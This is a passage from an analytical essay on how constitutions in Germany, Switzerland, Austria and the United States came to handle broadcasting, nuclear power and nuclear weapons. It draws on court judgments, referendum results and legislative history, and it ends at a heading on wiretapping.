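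The Court derived from this a set of duties that the text does not mention. Neither the state nor any one social group may dominate a broadcaster. All the important groups must have influence in its governing bodies and a say in its programmes. The programmes must meet a minimum standard of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. Legislatures must put these requirements into statutes. Adenauer's company did not meet them because the government owned all of it. The Court was willing to assume that the programme principles in the company's charter were good, but the government, as owner, could rewrite the charter at any time.

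Adenauer could not override the judgment by amending the constitution. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and one chamber consists of the state governments, which had just refused to join his company. A few months later, the states founded the second channel themselves by treaty.

### A regulatory order from one sentence

Twenty years later, the shortage of channels was easing, and companies wanted to broadcast. The Saarland was the first state to let them, and one company had been trying to get a licence there since 1967. In the *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court declared the Saarland's rules for private German-language broadcasting void. The statute let the state government refuse any applicant, had no rule for choosing among applicants when frequencies ran short, and limited the public's representatives to an advisory committee of at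 most thirteen members.

More important for the future, the Court held that private broadcasting would need such rules even if scarcity ended. It saw no assurance that competition would produce a full range of opinion. The press had reached a rough balance over a long history, but broadcasting had not, and money and frequencies might end up in a few hands. Mistakes would be hard to undo, since a legislature can seldom take back influence over opinion once someone has it. The legislature could secure variety within each broadcaster or across all of them together, but it had to make the essential choices itself and not leave them to ministers. The Court gave it more latitude for trials limited in time or area, because trials are a way to gain experience.

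By the time of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986), most states had allowed private companies to broadcast. Members of the federal parliament from the Social Democratic Party challenged Lower Saxony's statute. The judges upheld its main features, struck down several details and described a "dual order" of public and private broadcasting. Public broadcasters must provide the whole population with a comprehensive service, the "basic provision", and are entitled to the technology, staff and money this requires. As long as they do so, the law may set lower standards for private stations, which depend on advertising and therefore need large audiences. The law must still ensure that private broadcasting gives minority opinions a chance to be heard and that no one gains predominant power over public opinion.

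This time the Court said openly that technical change affects what the constitution means. It examined the state of the industry in some detail, noting that cable was available to about 18 percent of households and that only a little over a third of those had connected. It also cited a widespread view that advertising could support two or at most three private channels with a full range of programmes. That estimate soon proved too low, which shows the weakness of tying a constitutional rule to a market forecast. Still, the method was flexible enough for the duties to move from a few public corporations to a mixed system in 25 years without a change to the constitutional sentence they rested on.

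It is harder to judge how legitimate this was. Elected legislatures wrote the broadcasting laws, as the judges insisted they should. But nobody had voted for the conditions those laws had to meet, and only the Court or a two-thirds majority in both chambers could relax them.

Austria did much the same by amendment. A constitutional law of 1974 defines broadcasting as a public task and requires a statute guaranteeing its objectivity, balance, variety of opinion and independence. These duties are close to those the German judges had found in Article 5. The Austrian parliament can pass a constitutional law by a two-thirds vote, without a referendum, so Austria had less need for judges to reinterpret the constitution. But the amended constitution was still rigid, because it allowed broadcasting only on the basis of a federal statute, and for years parliament passed one only for the public broadcaster.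 In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the resulting monopoly violated freedom of expression.

### Three votes in Switzerland

The Swiss had read the postal clause broadly since the 1850s. According to the Bundesrat's *Botschaft betreffend einen Verfassungsartikel über Radio und Fernsehen* (1973), a message to parliament from the seven-member government, the federation treated the telegraph as part of its postal monopoly in 1851 and later treated the telephone as part of both post and telegraph. Soon after 1904 it turned down hotels that wanted private radio-telegraph links because it considered radio a federal matter. After the Second World War parliament decided that the clause covered broadcasting's masts and cables but not its programmes, a limit that politicians imposed on themselves, as they had with aviation.

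They needed three attempts to get an article.

| | 3 March 1957 | 26 September 1976 | 2 December 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 42.8% | 43.3% | 68.7% |
| Cantons in favour | 9 full, 3 half | three and a half | all |
| On programmes | Regard for the cultural needs of cantons, regions and language areas | Objective, balanced information; respect for persons and religious belief; freedom within these limits | Fair account of events; variety of views; independence and autonomy |
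| Parties against | Free Democrats, Democrats | Social Democrats and smaller left-wing parties | None |

The first text failed because of television. Bolliger (2010), in *Verkoppelung von Radio und Fernsehen wird als Schlaumeierei taxiert*, reports that the Swiss then held about a million radio licences and only 15,000 for television. Opponents accused the authorities of tying unpopular television to popular radio so that they could later use radio revenue to subsidise television. Their slogan was "No radio franc for television". Voters accepted an article on nuclear energy later the same year, so the defeat was not a general refusal to update the constitution.

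By the 1970s most households had a television, and people argued about what it showed. *Wie frei sollen Radio und TV sein?* (Menzi 2010) describes a campaign split between left and right. The right wanted the constitution to require impartial reporting. The left called the promised freedom of programming an empty phrase that politicians could interpret as they pleased. Many voters found the text hostile to freedom, and critics thought it vague despite its length. Hardly anyone disputed that programmes needed a constitutional basis.

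Swiss television went ahead without a constitutional amendment. The trial service was due to end on 31 December 1957, and the government had just lost the vote on an amendment that would have given a permanent service a firm legal basis. Four days before the deadline, it gave the national broadcaster, SRG, a ten-year licence. Because of the defeat, it ruled out federal subsidies and money from radio fees. Parliament approved a loan at market interest, for which the government could cite only the old custom that the federation may support useful causes. Newspaper publishers, afraid of losing advertisers, paid two million francs a year to keep advertising off television. Their obligation ended in 1961, far sooner than expected, when 180,000 households had television licences. By then the publishers had paid more than eight million francs.

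This supports Strauss's view that a country will find a way to manage without an amendment, although the amendment's rejection did affect how the service was funded. But the arrangement left broadcasters exposed, because the government could take away the licences it granted. The Bundesrat had done so in 1939, when it suspended SRG's licence and kept programmes under state control until July 1945. The emergency was real, but no constitutional article on broadcasting limited the government's response.

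For the third attempt, the government consulted on two drafts, one that only gave the federation the power and one that also described what radio and television were for. Menzi (2010), in *Im dritten Anlauf klappt es*, reports that most of those consulted preferred the fuller version. Some people attributed the earlier defeats to the first text being too short and the second too long. In the Amtliches Bulletin (1983), parliament's official record, the spokesman for the upper house's committee doubted that it was so simple. He blamed the first defeat on fear for radio and the second on general unease with broadcasting.

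The unease was still there in the debates recorded in the Amtliches Bulletin's *Bundesverfassung (Radio- und Fernsehartikel)* (1984), where the same spokesman complained that television had several times given an opponent of a planned army training ground prime time before the evening news, but had never done the same for its supporters. The upper house wanted the constitution to demand "objective" reporting, while the lower house preferred *sachgerecht*, roughly "fair to the facts". The upper house accepted *sachgerecht*, and in return the lower house accepted "autonomy" instead of "free design" of programmes. After these compromises over wording, even SRG's sharpest critics accepted the text, and every party supported it.

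The new article also left room for competitors, because neither it nor the drafts mentioned a monopoly. Its wording, printed in the Bundesrat's voters' booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 1984* (1984), extends federal power to "other forms" of public distribution by telecommunications, which was meant to cover cable and satellites. Like the 1976 text, the article required an independent body to hear complaints. Such a body already existed, but the Bundesrat conceded in the booklet that it needed a sound legal basis. In the year before the vote, the government had licensed 55 local radio and television trials, all set to expire by the end of 1988.

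Support was strongest in Geneva, Basel-Stadt and Ticino. Menzi suggests that voters there most wanted order on the air because foreign stations interfered with reception. Legislation under the article came slowly, and the houses of parliament were still settling their last differences over the Radio and Television Act in March 1991, more than six years after the vote (Amtliches Bulletin, 1991).

### What constitutional status has meant for the licence fee

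On 8 March 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative, launched mainly by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, to cut the annual household broadcasting fee from 335 francs to 200 and exempt businesses altogether. Zeller (2026), in *Popular initiative to halve SRG funding clearly rejected*, reports that 61.95 percent voted against it on a turnout of 55.8 percent, although early polls had pointed to a narrow yes. In 2018, 71.6 percent had voted against abolishing the fee.

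Both proposals would have rewritten Article 93, which took over the 1984 provisions when the Swiss adopted a new constitution in 1999. The earlier one would have changed most of the article's paragraphs (Bundesrat, 2016), and the later one would have put the figure of 200 francs into the constitution itself (Bundesrat, 2024). A Swiss popular initiative at federal level can only propose a constitutional amendment, so opponents of the fee would have needed a majority of voters and cantons even if the constitution had never mentioned broadcasting. That requirement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that constitutional status protects public broadcasting.

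The Swiss government is cutting the fee without an amendment, to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 in 2029, and exempting most businesses that pay value added tax. Article 93 protects SRG's independence and gives broadcasting a public purpose, but it leaves the fee to ordinary rules. That is probably sensible, since a fee fixed in the constitution would need a national vote whenever costs changed. Germany differs somewhat because the 1986 judgment obliges the state to fund public broadcasters well enough to do their job.

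### Scarcity in America, and after it

The United States never seriously needed an amendment for broadcasting. Congress relied on its power over interstate commerce, as it had for aircraft, and radio waves crossed state lines more obviously than most planes did. The First Amendment posed the difficulty because it forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. A law requiring newspapers to hold a government licence, for example, would plainly be invalid.

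Congress tightened its control of radio after a looser licensing system failed. Under a 1912 statute, anyone eligible could get a licence, and in 1926 a court held that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned. Stations changed frequencies and raised their power until they interfered with one another's signals. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could refuse a licence unless granting it would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but forbade the commission to censor. In 1934 Congress transferred these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still regulates broadcasting.

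The US Supreme Court reconciled licensing with free speech through the scarcity argument. Nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may broadcast and keep everyone else off the air. Those excluded have as much right to speak as the licence holder, so the licence holder is more like a trustee than an owner, and the government may attach duties to the licence. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Court used the first steps of this argument to uphold rules limiting the big networks' control over local stations. It completed the argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court unanimously upheld the FCC's order to give him the time, holding that listeners' rights outweigh those of broadcasters. Five years later,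 it unanimously struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right of reply in newspapers.

The economist Ronald Coase had already challenged the scarcity argument in 1959. He pointed out that newsprint and land are scarce too, yet nobody infers that the government should decide who may publish. He argued that the government could sell frequencies to the highest bidder and let courts deal with interference as they deal with trespass. This is a good answer to the problem of jamming, but it does not address the German judges' other worry, that a few rich owners might come to dominate public opinion. The American doctrine did not rest on that worry.

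The growth in channels undermined the American rules but not the German ones. The FCC stopped enforcing its fairness doctrine in 1987, partly because the number of stations had grown so much. The doctrine had required stations to cover public controversies from contrasting sides. In 1994 the Supreme Court refused to extend *Red Lion* to cable television, which has no comparable shortage of frequencies. It has never overruled *Red Lion* for ordinary broadcasting, though Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2009 that its factual basis had gone. Over-the-air stations still hold temporary licences and must serve the public interest, a duty that no newspaper, cable channel or website has.

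How far an official may use that duty came into dispute in September 2025. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and suggested that stations carrying the show might face consequences over their licences. ABC took Kimmel off the air the same day and brought him back within a week. Carr said he was only holding licensees to their obligations. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, compared the warning to a gangster's threat. The FCC had made no ruling that a court could review, but it could pressure stations without one because a large owner of ABC stations was waiting for it to approve a merger. That December Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally independent of the president. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had addressed this danger in 1986, when it struck down the parts of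 Lower Saxony's law that let a government authority decide on broadcasting licences.

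## Why did nuclear power get constitutional articles and nuclear weapons hardly any?

Swiss voters accepted a constitutional article on nuclear energy in November 1957, less than nine months after rejecting one on broadcasting. West Germany amended its Basic Law to cover nuclear energy two years later. Until then, neither constitution had included it in the list of federal powers. Nuclear weapons required no new federal power because defence was already a national responsibility. They did raise the structural question of who may order their use, which the United States answered without amending its constitution.

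### Two sentences in Switzerland

*Einmütig bereitet die Schweiz der Atomenergie den Weg* (Bolliger, 2010) reports that the Swiss federation dealt with nuclear matters through one-off decrees until the mid-1950s. By then the government and private investors were planning experimental reactors, fuel was hard to get, and people who worked with the technology or lived near it needed protection. The government asked for a general power in spring 1957. Parliament, the Bundesversammlung, put the proposed article to the voters through its *Bundesbeschluss über die Ergänzung der Bundesverfassung durch einen Artikel 24quinquies* (1957). One sentence of the article makes legislation on atomic energy a federal matter, and the other requires the federation to issue rules against the dangers of ionising radiation.

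Both houses approved the article unanimously without changing a word. In an extract from the debate reproduced by Swissvotes, a speaker argued that legislation had to cover the new force partly to avoid misdirecting it, but above all to prevent harm. Every party supported the article and nobody organised against it. It won 77.3 percent of the vote and a majority in every canton. The timing probably helped, because Switzerland had no nuclear power station until 1969 and so nobody lived near one when they voted in 1957.

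The agreement broke down in the 1970s. Like the later campaigners against the broadcasting fee, opponents of nuclear power who launched a popular initiative had to propose a constitutional amendment, even when a statute would have worked as well.

| Date | Proposal | Level | Yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Nov 1957 | Federal power over nuclear energy | Constitution | 77.3% | Accepted |
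| 1 Apr 1962 | Ban on nuclear weapons | Constitution | 34.8% | Rejected |
| 26 May 1963 | Compulsory referendum before acquiring nuclear weapons | Constitution | 37.8% | Rejected |
| 18 Feb 1979 | Local vetoes over nuclear plants | Constitution | 48.8% | Rejected |
| 20 May 1979 | Stricter licensing | Ordinary law | 68.9% | Accepted |
| 23 Sep 1984 | No further plants | Constitution | 45.0% | Rejected |
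| 23 Sep 1990 | Phase-out | Constitution | 47.1% | Rejected |
| 23 Sep 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | Constitution | 54.5% | Accepted |
| 18 May 2003 | Phase-out | Constitution | 33.7% | Rejected |
| 18 May 2003 | Renewed moratorium | Constitution | 41.6% | Rejected |
| 27 Nov 2016 | Fixed closing dates | Constitution | 45.8% | Rejected |
| 21 May 2017 | Energy Act barring new plants | Ordinary law | 58.2% | Accepted |

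The initiative of February 1979 would have added seven paragraphs to the original two (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «zur Wahrung der Volksrechte»*, 1978). It narrowly lost, but it seems to have changed the law. Parliament had prepared a stricter licensing statute as an alternative. According to Swissvotes, the electricity industry opposed the statute during consultation but later accepted it because the initiative went so much further. Strauss's test of relevance covers only amendments that pass, so it would not capture this kind of effect.

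Switzerland's 1990 moratorium is a rare example of a sunset clause in a constitution. Four years after the Chernobyl disaster, voters added a transitional provision that banned the licensing of new nuclear plants for ten years. It did little by itself, since the last Swiss plant had opened in 1984 and the one serious project left, at Kaiseraugst, had already collapsed. But it let a divided country postpone the question. Voters rejected a permanent phase-out on the same day, and the moratorium lapsed in 2000 without needing a majority of people and cantons to repeal it.

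Attempts to settle the future of Swiss nuclear power permanently in the constitution repeatedly failed by similar margins. The 1984 initiative against further plants lost by 931,245 votes to 762,792, according to the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1984* (1984). The 2016 initiative for fixed closing dates lost by 1,300,860 to 1,099,409, according to the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (2017). Six months after the 2016 vote, voters accepted a statute that bars licences for new plants but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe.

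The constitution still only makes nuclear energy a federal matter, so parliament can lift the ban by ordinary law, subject to a referendum if enough citizens demand one. The government proposed such a law in August 2025 in response to a new popular initiative that would amend the constitution to allow every climate-friendly way of generating electricity.

### Germany's amendment, and the words added to it

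In the 1950s West Germany had no federal law on civil nuclear power. The law of the occupying powers still applied, and several states had passed provisional acts. *Atomgesetz AtG* (Joost, 2015) describes this as the gap that the federal Atomic Energy Act filled. In December 1956 the government sent parliament a draft of the Act together with a constitutional amendment. The amendment covered the "production and use of nuclear energy", the building of installations, protection against radiation and the disposal of waste (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ergänzung des Grundgesetzes*, 1956). A second clause let the federation have the states carry out the law on its behalf, so federal ministers could give them instructions.

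That draft did not win the two-thirds majority it needed. Parliament took up the matter again on 3 December 1959, this time with a bill from the opposition Social Democrats. The minutes, the Deutscher Bundestag's *92. Sitzung* (1959), show why members wanted a federal law. That morning a Social Democrat asked about reports of 133 leaks in the research reactor at Garching, near Munich. The minister for nuclear energy replied that these had apparently been faults in individual welds, found before assembly. He also quoted a statement from the Bavarian interior ministry, which had sole responsibility for the reactor's safety under the existing law. He promised that once the Act passed, the authorities would check every reactor in the country again.

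The version that became law added three words to the 1956 text, so that federal power covers nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes". This is as close as the Basic Law comes to mentioning nuclear weapons, but it does not ban them, because it limits only the power granted in that clause and the power over defence is granted elsewhere. Germany's commitments not to make or own nuclear weapons come from treaties, beginning with Adenauer's promise to his allies in 1954.

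### Statutes that changed direction

The United States regulated civil nuclear power through ordinary legislation and never needed a constitutional amendment. The federal government had built the first reactors itself during the Second World War, and by 1946 the Supreme Court read the commerce power broadly enough to cover an electricity industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that made them. Congress reversed much of that policy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences.

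German majorities changed course more often. The 1959 Act set out to promote nuclear power. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens changed its purpose to ending commercial nuclear power in an orderly way, and gave each reactor a remaining quota of electricity. In 2010 a conservative-liberal coalition extended the reactors' lives by twelve years on average. Months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the same coalition set closing dates running to the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the Bundestag voted in November 2022 on letting the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, as Abarzúa (2022) reports in *Befristeter Weiterbetrieb geplant*. They closed on that day. The Act now bars new licences for commercial reactors, according to FAOLEX's summary of its current terms, *Act on the peaceful utilization of atomic energy* (1959). The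 coalition that took office in 2025 did not agree to bring the reactors back.

All this happened under the same constitutional clause, but changing direction so quickly cost money. The companies sued over the 2011 law, and in *E.ON Kernkraft GmbH, RWE Power AG* (2016) the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it as a reasonable limit on property but required compensation for some investments and unused quotas. The government settled in 2021 for about 2.4 billion euros.

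Some Germans wanted to make the nuclear phase-out harder to reverse. A federal commission on nuclear waste asked the lawyer Alexander Roßnagel whether the Basic Law could contain it. His *Verankerung des Atomausstiegs im Grundgesetz* (2016) found five ways to do this. He preferred the least conspicuous, which was to replace "for peaceful purposes" in the competence clause with "for purposes of research and health care". Anyone in Germany could then have challenged a commercial reactor before the Constitutional Court, whereas only other organs of the state could have enforced a ban that was part of a general state objective, like the one on protecting the environment.

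Members of the commission objected that a constitution should not promote or ban individual technologies. Roßnagel replied that the Basic Law already mentions aircraft, railways, genetics and listening devices, and that it contains 35 prohibitions by his count, so another would not be unusual. This answers the complaint about style well, but it doesn't address the risk of being wrong about energy policy. The winter of 2022 illustrated that risk six years later. The government needed a simple majority to run three reactors for fifteen more weeks, but would have needed two-thirds of both chambers if the closing date had been in the constitution. The Basic Law still has the 1959 wording.

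### Austria's ban

Austria put its ban on nuclear power in its constitution, but only after the ban had been an ordinary statute for two decades. By 1978 the country had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and on 5 November parliament held a referendum on the law that would have allowed it to start operating. Voters rejected the law by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if it failed, and some conservatives who didn't oppose nuclear power may have voted no for that reason. Parliament nevertheless treated the result as binding and passed a statute banning nuclear power the next month.

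In July 1999 members of all five parliamentary parties proposed to raise the ban to constitutional rank. According to the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), the report of a committee that backed the proposal unanimously, they wanted to emphasize how broad support for the policy had become and to ensure that only an equally broad majority, two-thirds of parliament, could abandon it.

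The resulting law, the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999), has five short sections. It bans building nuclear fission plants to generate energy and starting up any that already exist. It also restricts the transport of fissile material and requires parliament to make those responsible for a nuclear accident pay for damage in Austria.

Section 1 of the constitutional law forbids anyone to make, store, transport, test or use nuclear weapons in Austria, or to build bases for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred Austria from owning nuclear weapons. The constitutional law also obliges the country to keep other states' weapons off its territory, even if they would be there only temporarily, which the treaty did not require, according to the Nationalrat.

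Passing a statute first and entrenching the rule later seems sensible. The country was split almost evenly in 1978, and a statute left it free to reconsider. By 1999 opinion had settled, so few people lost much through entrenchment. The wording has also aged reasonably well because it covers fission specifically and not fusion.

Palau, a Pacific island state, entrenched its position on nuclear weapons while the issue was still in dispute. Its 1981 constitution required three-quarters of voters to approve any nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States wanted access for nuclear-capable ships as part of an agreement on independence and aid. Majorities of Palauans repeatedly backed the agreement during the 1980s but never reached 75 percent, so the clause blocked it for a decade. In 1992 they amended the constitution so that a simple majority was enough for the agreement, and the next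 year they approved it.

### The Kalkar reactor and the "state of science and technology"

Germany's most useful contribution came from a judgment about how much detail a statute must contain. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial permit for a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court thought that plutonium had such serious implications for public safety and civil rights that parliament should set more concrete criteria for breeders, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

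In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court said that where the state regulates people's fundamental rights, parliament must make all the crucial choices itself rather than leave them to officials. How much it must settle depends on the subject and on how deeply a rule affects those rights. Not every important decision belongs to parliament, however, because the Basic Law gives some to other bodies. The chancellor, for example, sets the government's general policy.

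Whether to use nuclear power at all was such a choice, because of its effects on people's freedom and living conditions. So were the basic conditions for licensing a plant. Parliament had made both choices in the Atomic Energy Act, whose terms covered breeders. It did not have to announce that it accepted the particular risks of plutonium. Kalkar was only a prototype, and a decision about using breeders on an industrial scale was at least twelve years away.

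The judges had no legal standard for predicting how breeder technology would turn out, so they left that responsibility with the politicians. But they added that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question.

They then asked whether the Act was precise enough. It allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution against damage that was necessary under the "state of science and technology". The 1956 draft had asked merely for "sufficient" precautions, and said nothing of science. The judges compared three ways of tying a law to a moving technical standard:

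- The law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials then only have to find out what most practising engineers accept, which is easy, but the rules trail behind new developments.
- It can refer to the state of the art, which need not have won general acceptance. Protection improves sooner, and officials have a harder time establishing the facts.
- It can refer to the state of science and technology, as the Atomic Energy Act does. Precautions must then match the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet build what scientists consider necessary, the authority has to refuse the licence.

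The third formula is vague, but the judges thought that in this field vagueness protected people better than exact rules would. If parliament had specified the thickness of a reactor's outer wall in the Act in 1959, an operator with a wall that thick could have demanded a licence in 1978, whatever physicists had learned in between. Wording that stays open to new knowledge provides what the Federal Constitutional Court called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". Officials can also adjust safety measures faster than parliament can, and citizens can challenge the officials' decisions in court.

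The Act did not have to promise absolute safety either. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it must be. Everyone has to bear the remaining risk that practical reason cannot exclude.

Under the judgment, parliament decides whether to permit a technology and how strict the standard should be. Officials work out what that standard currently requires, judges review their decisions, and parliament reconsiders if the facts change. This arrangement requires no constitutional amendment and keeps elected politicians answerable for the main decision.

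The arrangement has weaknesses. The duty to re-examine had no deadline, and the judges left it largely to politicians to decide when a danger was probable enough to act on. A formula that refers to science also gives considerable power to whoever decides what the science shows. Parliament did return to Kalkar, setting up a commission of inquiry in 1979 and dropping an earlier reservation against starting the reactor in 1982.

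But the state of North Rhine-Westphalia ran the licensing procedure, and its governing party had turned against nuclear power. The plant was finished in 1985, but the state never issued an operating permit. The Constitutional Court held in 1990 that the state had to obey federal instructions, but the ruling came too late to save the project. It ended in March 1991 "for political reasons", according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the Karlsruhe research centre where the breeder began. The open wording had let officials keep up with science, but it also gave the reactor's opponents something to argue about for years.

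### How the decision to use the bomb came to rest with one person

Under a directive of July 1945, the air force was to drop atomic bombs on a list of targets as the bombs became available, without a separate presidential order for each city. Sole presidential control began as a restraint on generals on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when President Harry Truman ruled that no more bombs should be dropped without his express authority.

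Congress partly confirmed it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the bombs to the civilian commission and let the president transfer them to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". That clause covers the transfer of weapons, and the Act did not explicitly say who could order an attack. In September 1948 a National Security Council policy paper, NSC-30, left that decision to the president. Later arrangements developed through executive practice. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as an attack that cut them off from Washington. From 1962 the Kennedy administration fitted weapons with coded locks, and it became routine for a military aide to follow the president with the war plans in a briefcase.

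Today a president may consult advisers before ordering a launch but does not have to. Officers check that the order comes from the president. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, as General Robert Kehler, a former head of the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017. But nobody has a right of veto. The reason for this arrangement has changed since Truman's time. A land-based missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and a president who waited for a second signature might lose the missiles that were supposed to deter the attack.

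Critics say this amounts to a constitutional change that nobody voted for. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the secret wartime project to build the bomb became the model for the modern presidency. In his account, a permanent nuclear emergency accustomed Americans to official secrecy and to wars started without Congress. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She holds that nuclear weapons cannot be reconciled with the Constitution, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. She also reads the Second Amendment, on militias and the right to bear arms, as spreading military power across the population. Missiles let a government fight with the cooperation of very few people, instead of needing the consent of many soldiers who could refuse.

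Defenders of presidential control over nuclear weapons usually reply that the president must be able to answer a surprise attack. This argument dates back to 1787, when the framers changed Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war, and James Madison and Elbridge Gerry explained that the change left the executive free to repel sudden attacks. Defenders also point out that Congress has paid for the weapons for eighty years, knows how the system works and could change it by statute. Few lawyers accept Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2008 as protecting an individual right to keep weapons for self-defence.

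Presidents also took on sweeping powers in wars before the bomb existed, and Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 without a declaration and fought with conventional arms. The bomb is probably one of several causes of the growth in presidential power that Wills attributes to it.

These replies work much better for retaliation than for a first strike. Before a first strike, the president would often have time to consult someone, and the argument from sudden attack would not apply. In 1984 Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president obtain the consent of a committee of congressional leaders before any first use. Bills introduced since 2016 would require a declaration of war that expressly authorises first use. None has passed, and courts are very unlikely to rule on the question before an attack. So the practice persists, partly because Congress can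 avoid responsibility by leaving it alone.

### Refilling the House of Representatives

The bomb prompted Americans to propose constitutional amendments, but mainly about keeping the government running after a nuclear attack. State governors can usually appoint someone at once to a vacant Senate seat, but the Constitution requires House members to be elected. An attack that killed most of them could therefore leave the country without a working legislature for months. The Congressional Research Service's *House Vacancies* counts more than 30 amendments on the subject proposed by members of Congress from 1945 to 1962.

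Three of the proposed amendments passed the Senate. The first passed by 70 votes to 1 in June 1954 and would have let governors appoint temporary members once a national emergency had left more than 145 seats, a third of the House, vacant. The second, which raised the threshold to half the seats, passed by 76 to 3 in May 1955. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Approaches to Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2009), which also reports that the House took no action on the first. The third passed by 70 to 18 in February 1960, after senators had added two unrelated proposals, one to ban taxes on voting and one to give Washington, D.C., a say in presidential elections. The House removed the original provision for nuclear war and the ban on voting taxes, and the part about Washington became the Twenty-third Amendment in 1961.

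The House seems to have objected on principle, because nobody has ever sat in it without winning an election. The attacks of September 2001 revived the proposed amendments, and in June 2004 the House defeated one by 353 votes to 63. It chose measures that were easier to adopt. The following Congress passed a statute requiring states to hold special elections within 49 days once the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies. The House also adopted a rule that lets it work with a reduced quorum after a catastrophe.

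That rule may be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires "a majority" of each house to be present but does not say whether dead members count. If 300 of the 435 representatives died, a majority of all seats would be 218, more than the 135 survivors, while a majority of the living would be 68. Nobody has settled which reading is right, and it would be risky to leave the question open until an attack.

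Missing or unconscious members pose a further problem because their seats are not vacant. After Representative Gladys Spellman of Maryland fell into a coma in October 1980, 210 days passed before a successor took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024).

The special-elections statute has also had little practical effect on the states. Roll Call's *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’* (2024) reports that 15 of the 27 state election officials who answered a government survey did not know the law existed, and that only nine states had adopted parts of it in their own legislation. The latest proposed amendment, introduced on 2 July 2026, would have each representative name at least five possible stand-ins, according to PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 199 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026). The Senate approved the same idea almost unanimously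 in the 1950s, except that governors would have chosen the replacements.

### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

The only successful amendment with a nuclear connection concerns the president's health. Under the original Constitution, the vice president took over if the president died or was unable to serve, but there was no rule on who decides that a president is unable to serve or how to replace a vice president. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in February 1967, lets a president hand over power temporarily by letter, and lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve. If the president disagrees, Congress decides. When the vice presidency falls vacant, the president nominates a successor and both houses vote on the nominee.

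The immediate reasons for the Twenty-Fifth Amendment were presidential illness and an assassination. Eisenhower had a heart attack in 1955 and a stroke in 1957. After John Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson, who had also survived a heart attack, served for fourteen months without a vice president. The next two in line were 71 and 86 years old. In his January 1965 State of the Union speech, Johnson promised proposals to ensure continuity of leadership, and Senator Birch Bayh reintroduced his amendment two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 4*.

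In his message to Congress that month, Johnson warned against trusting national security to the "immobilized hands or uncomprehending mind of a Commander in Chief unable to command". He did not need to mention nuclear weapons, because people already knew that a commander in chief might have to decide quickly whether to use them.

It is hard to say how much difference this made. James Garfield lay dying for eleven weeks in 1881, and a stroke in 1919 left Woodrow Wilson seriously disabled for the last seventeen months of his presidency, but neither case led to an amendment. What had changed by the 1960s plausibly included both the need for a president who could respond within minutes and the shock of an assassination that the country had followed on television.

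The Twenty-fifth Amendment does more to preserve the chain of command than to restrain it. It provides for a president who is unable to give orders. If a president were able to order a launch but should not, the vice president and eight of the fifteen cabinet secretaries would have to agree in writing to stop it, and they would have only minutes before the missiles left.

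## How did old rights come to cover the telephone and the internet?

The amendments for broadcasting and nuclear energy mostly settled who could regulate them. That question caused little trouble for telephones in the United States, because Congress could treat calls between states as commerce. The harder question was whether the police could listen in. The Fourth Amendment, adopted in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and a telephone call is not obviously any of these. The amendment's text has never changed, but after almost forty years American courts applied it to phone calls, and they are still deciding how far it covers the records that phones create.

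### Wiretapping from Olmstead to Katz

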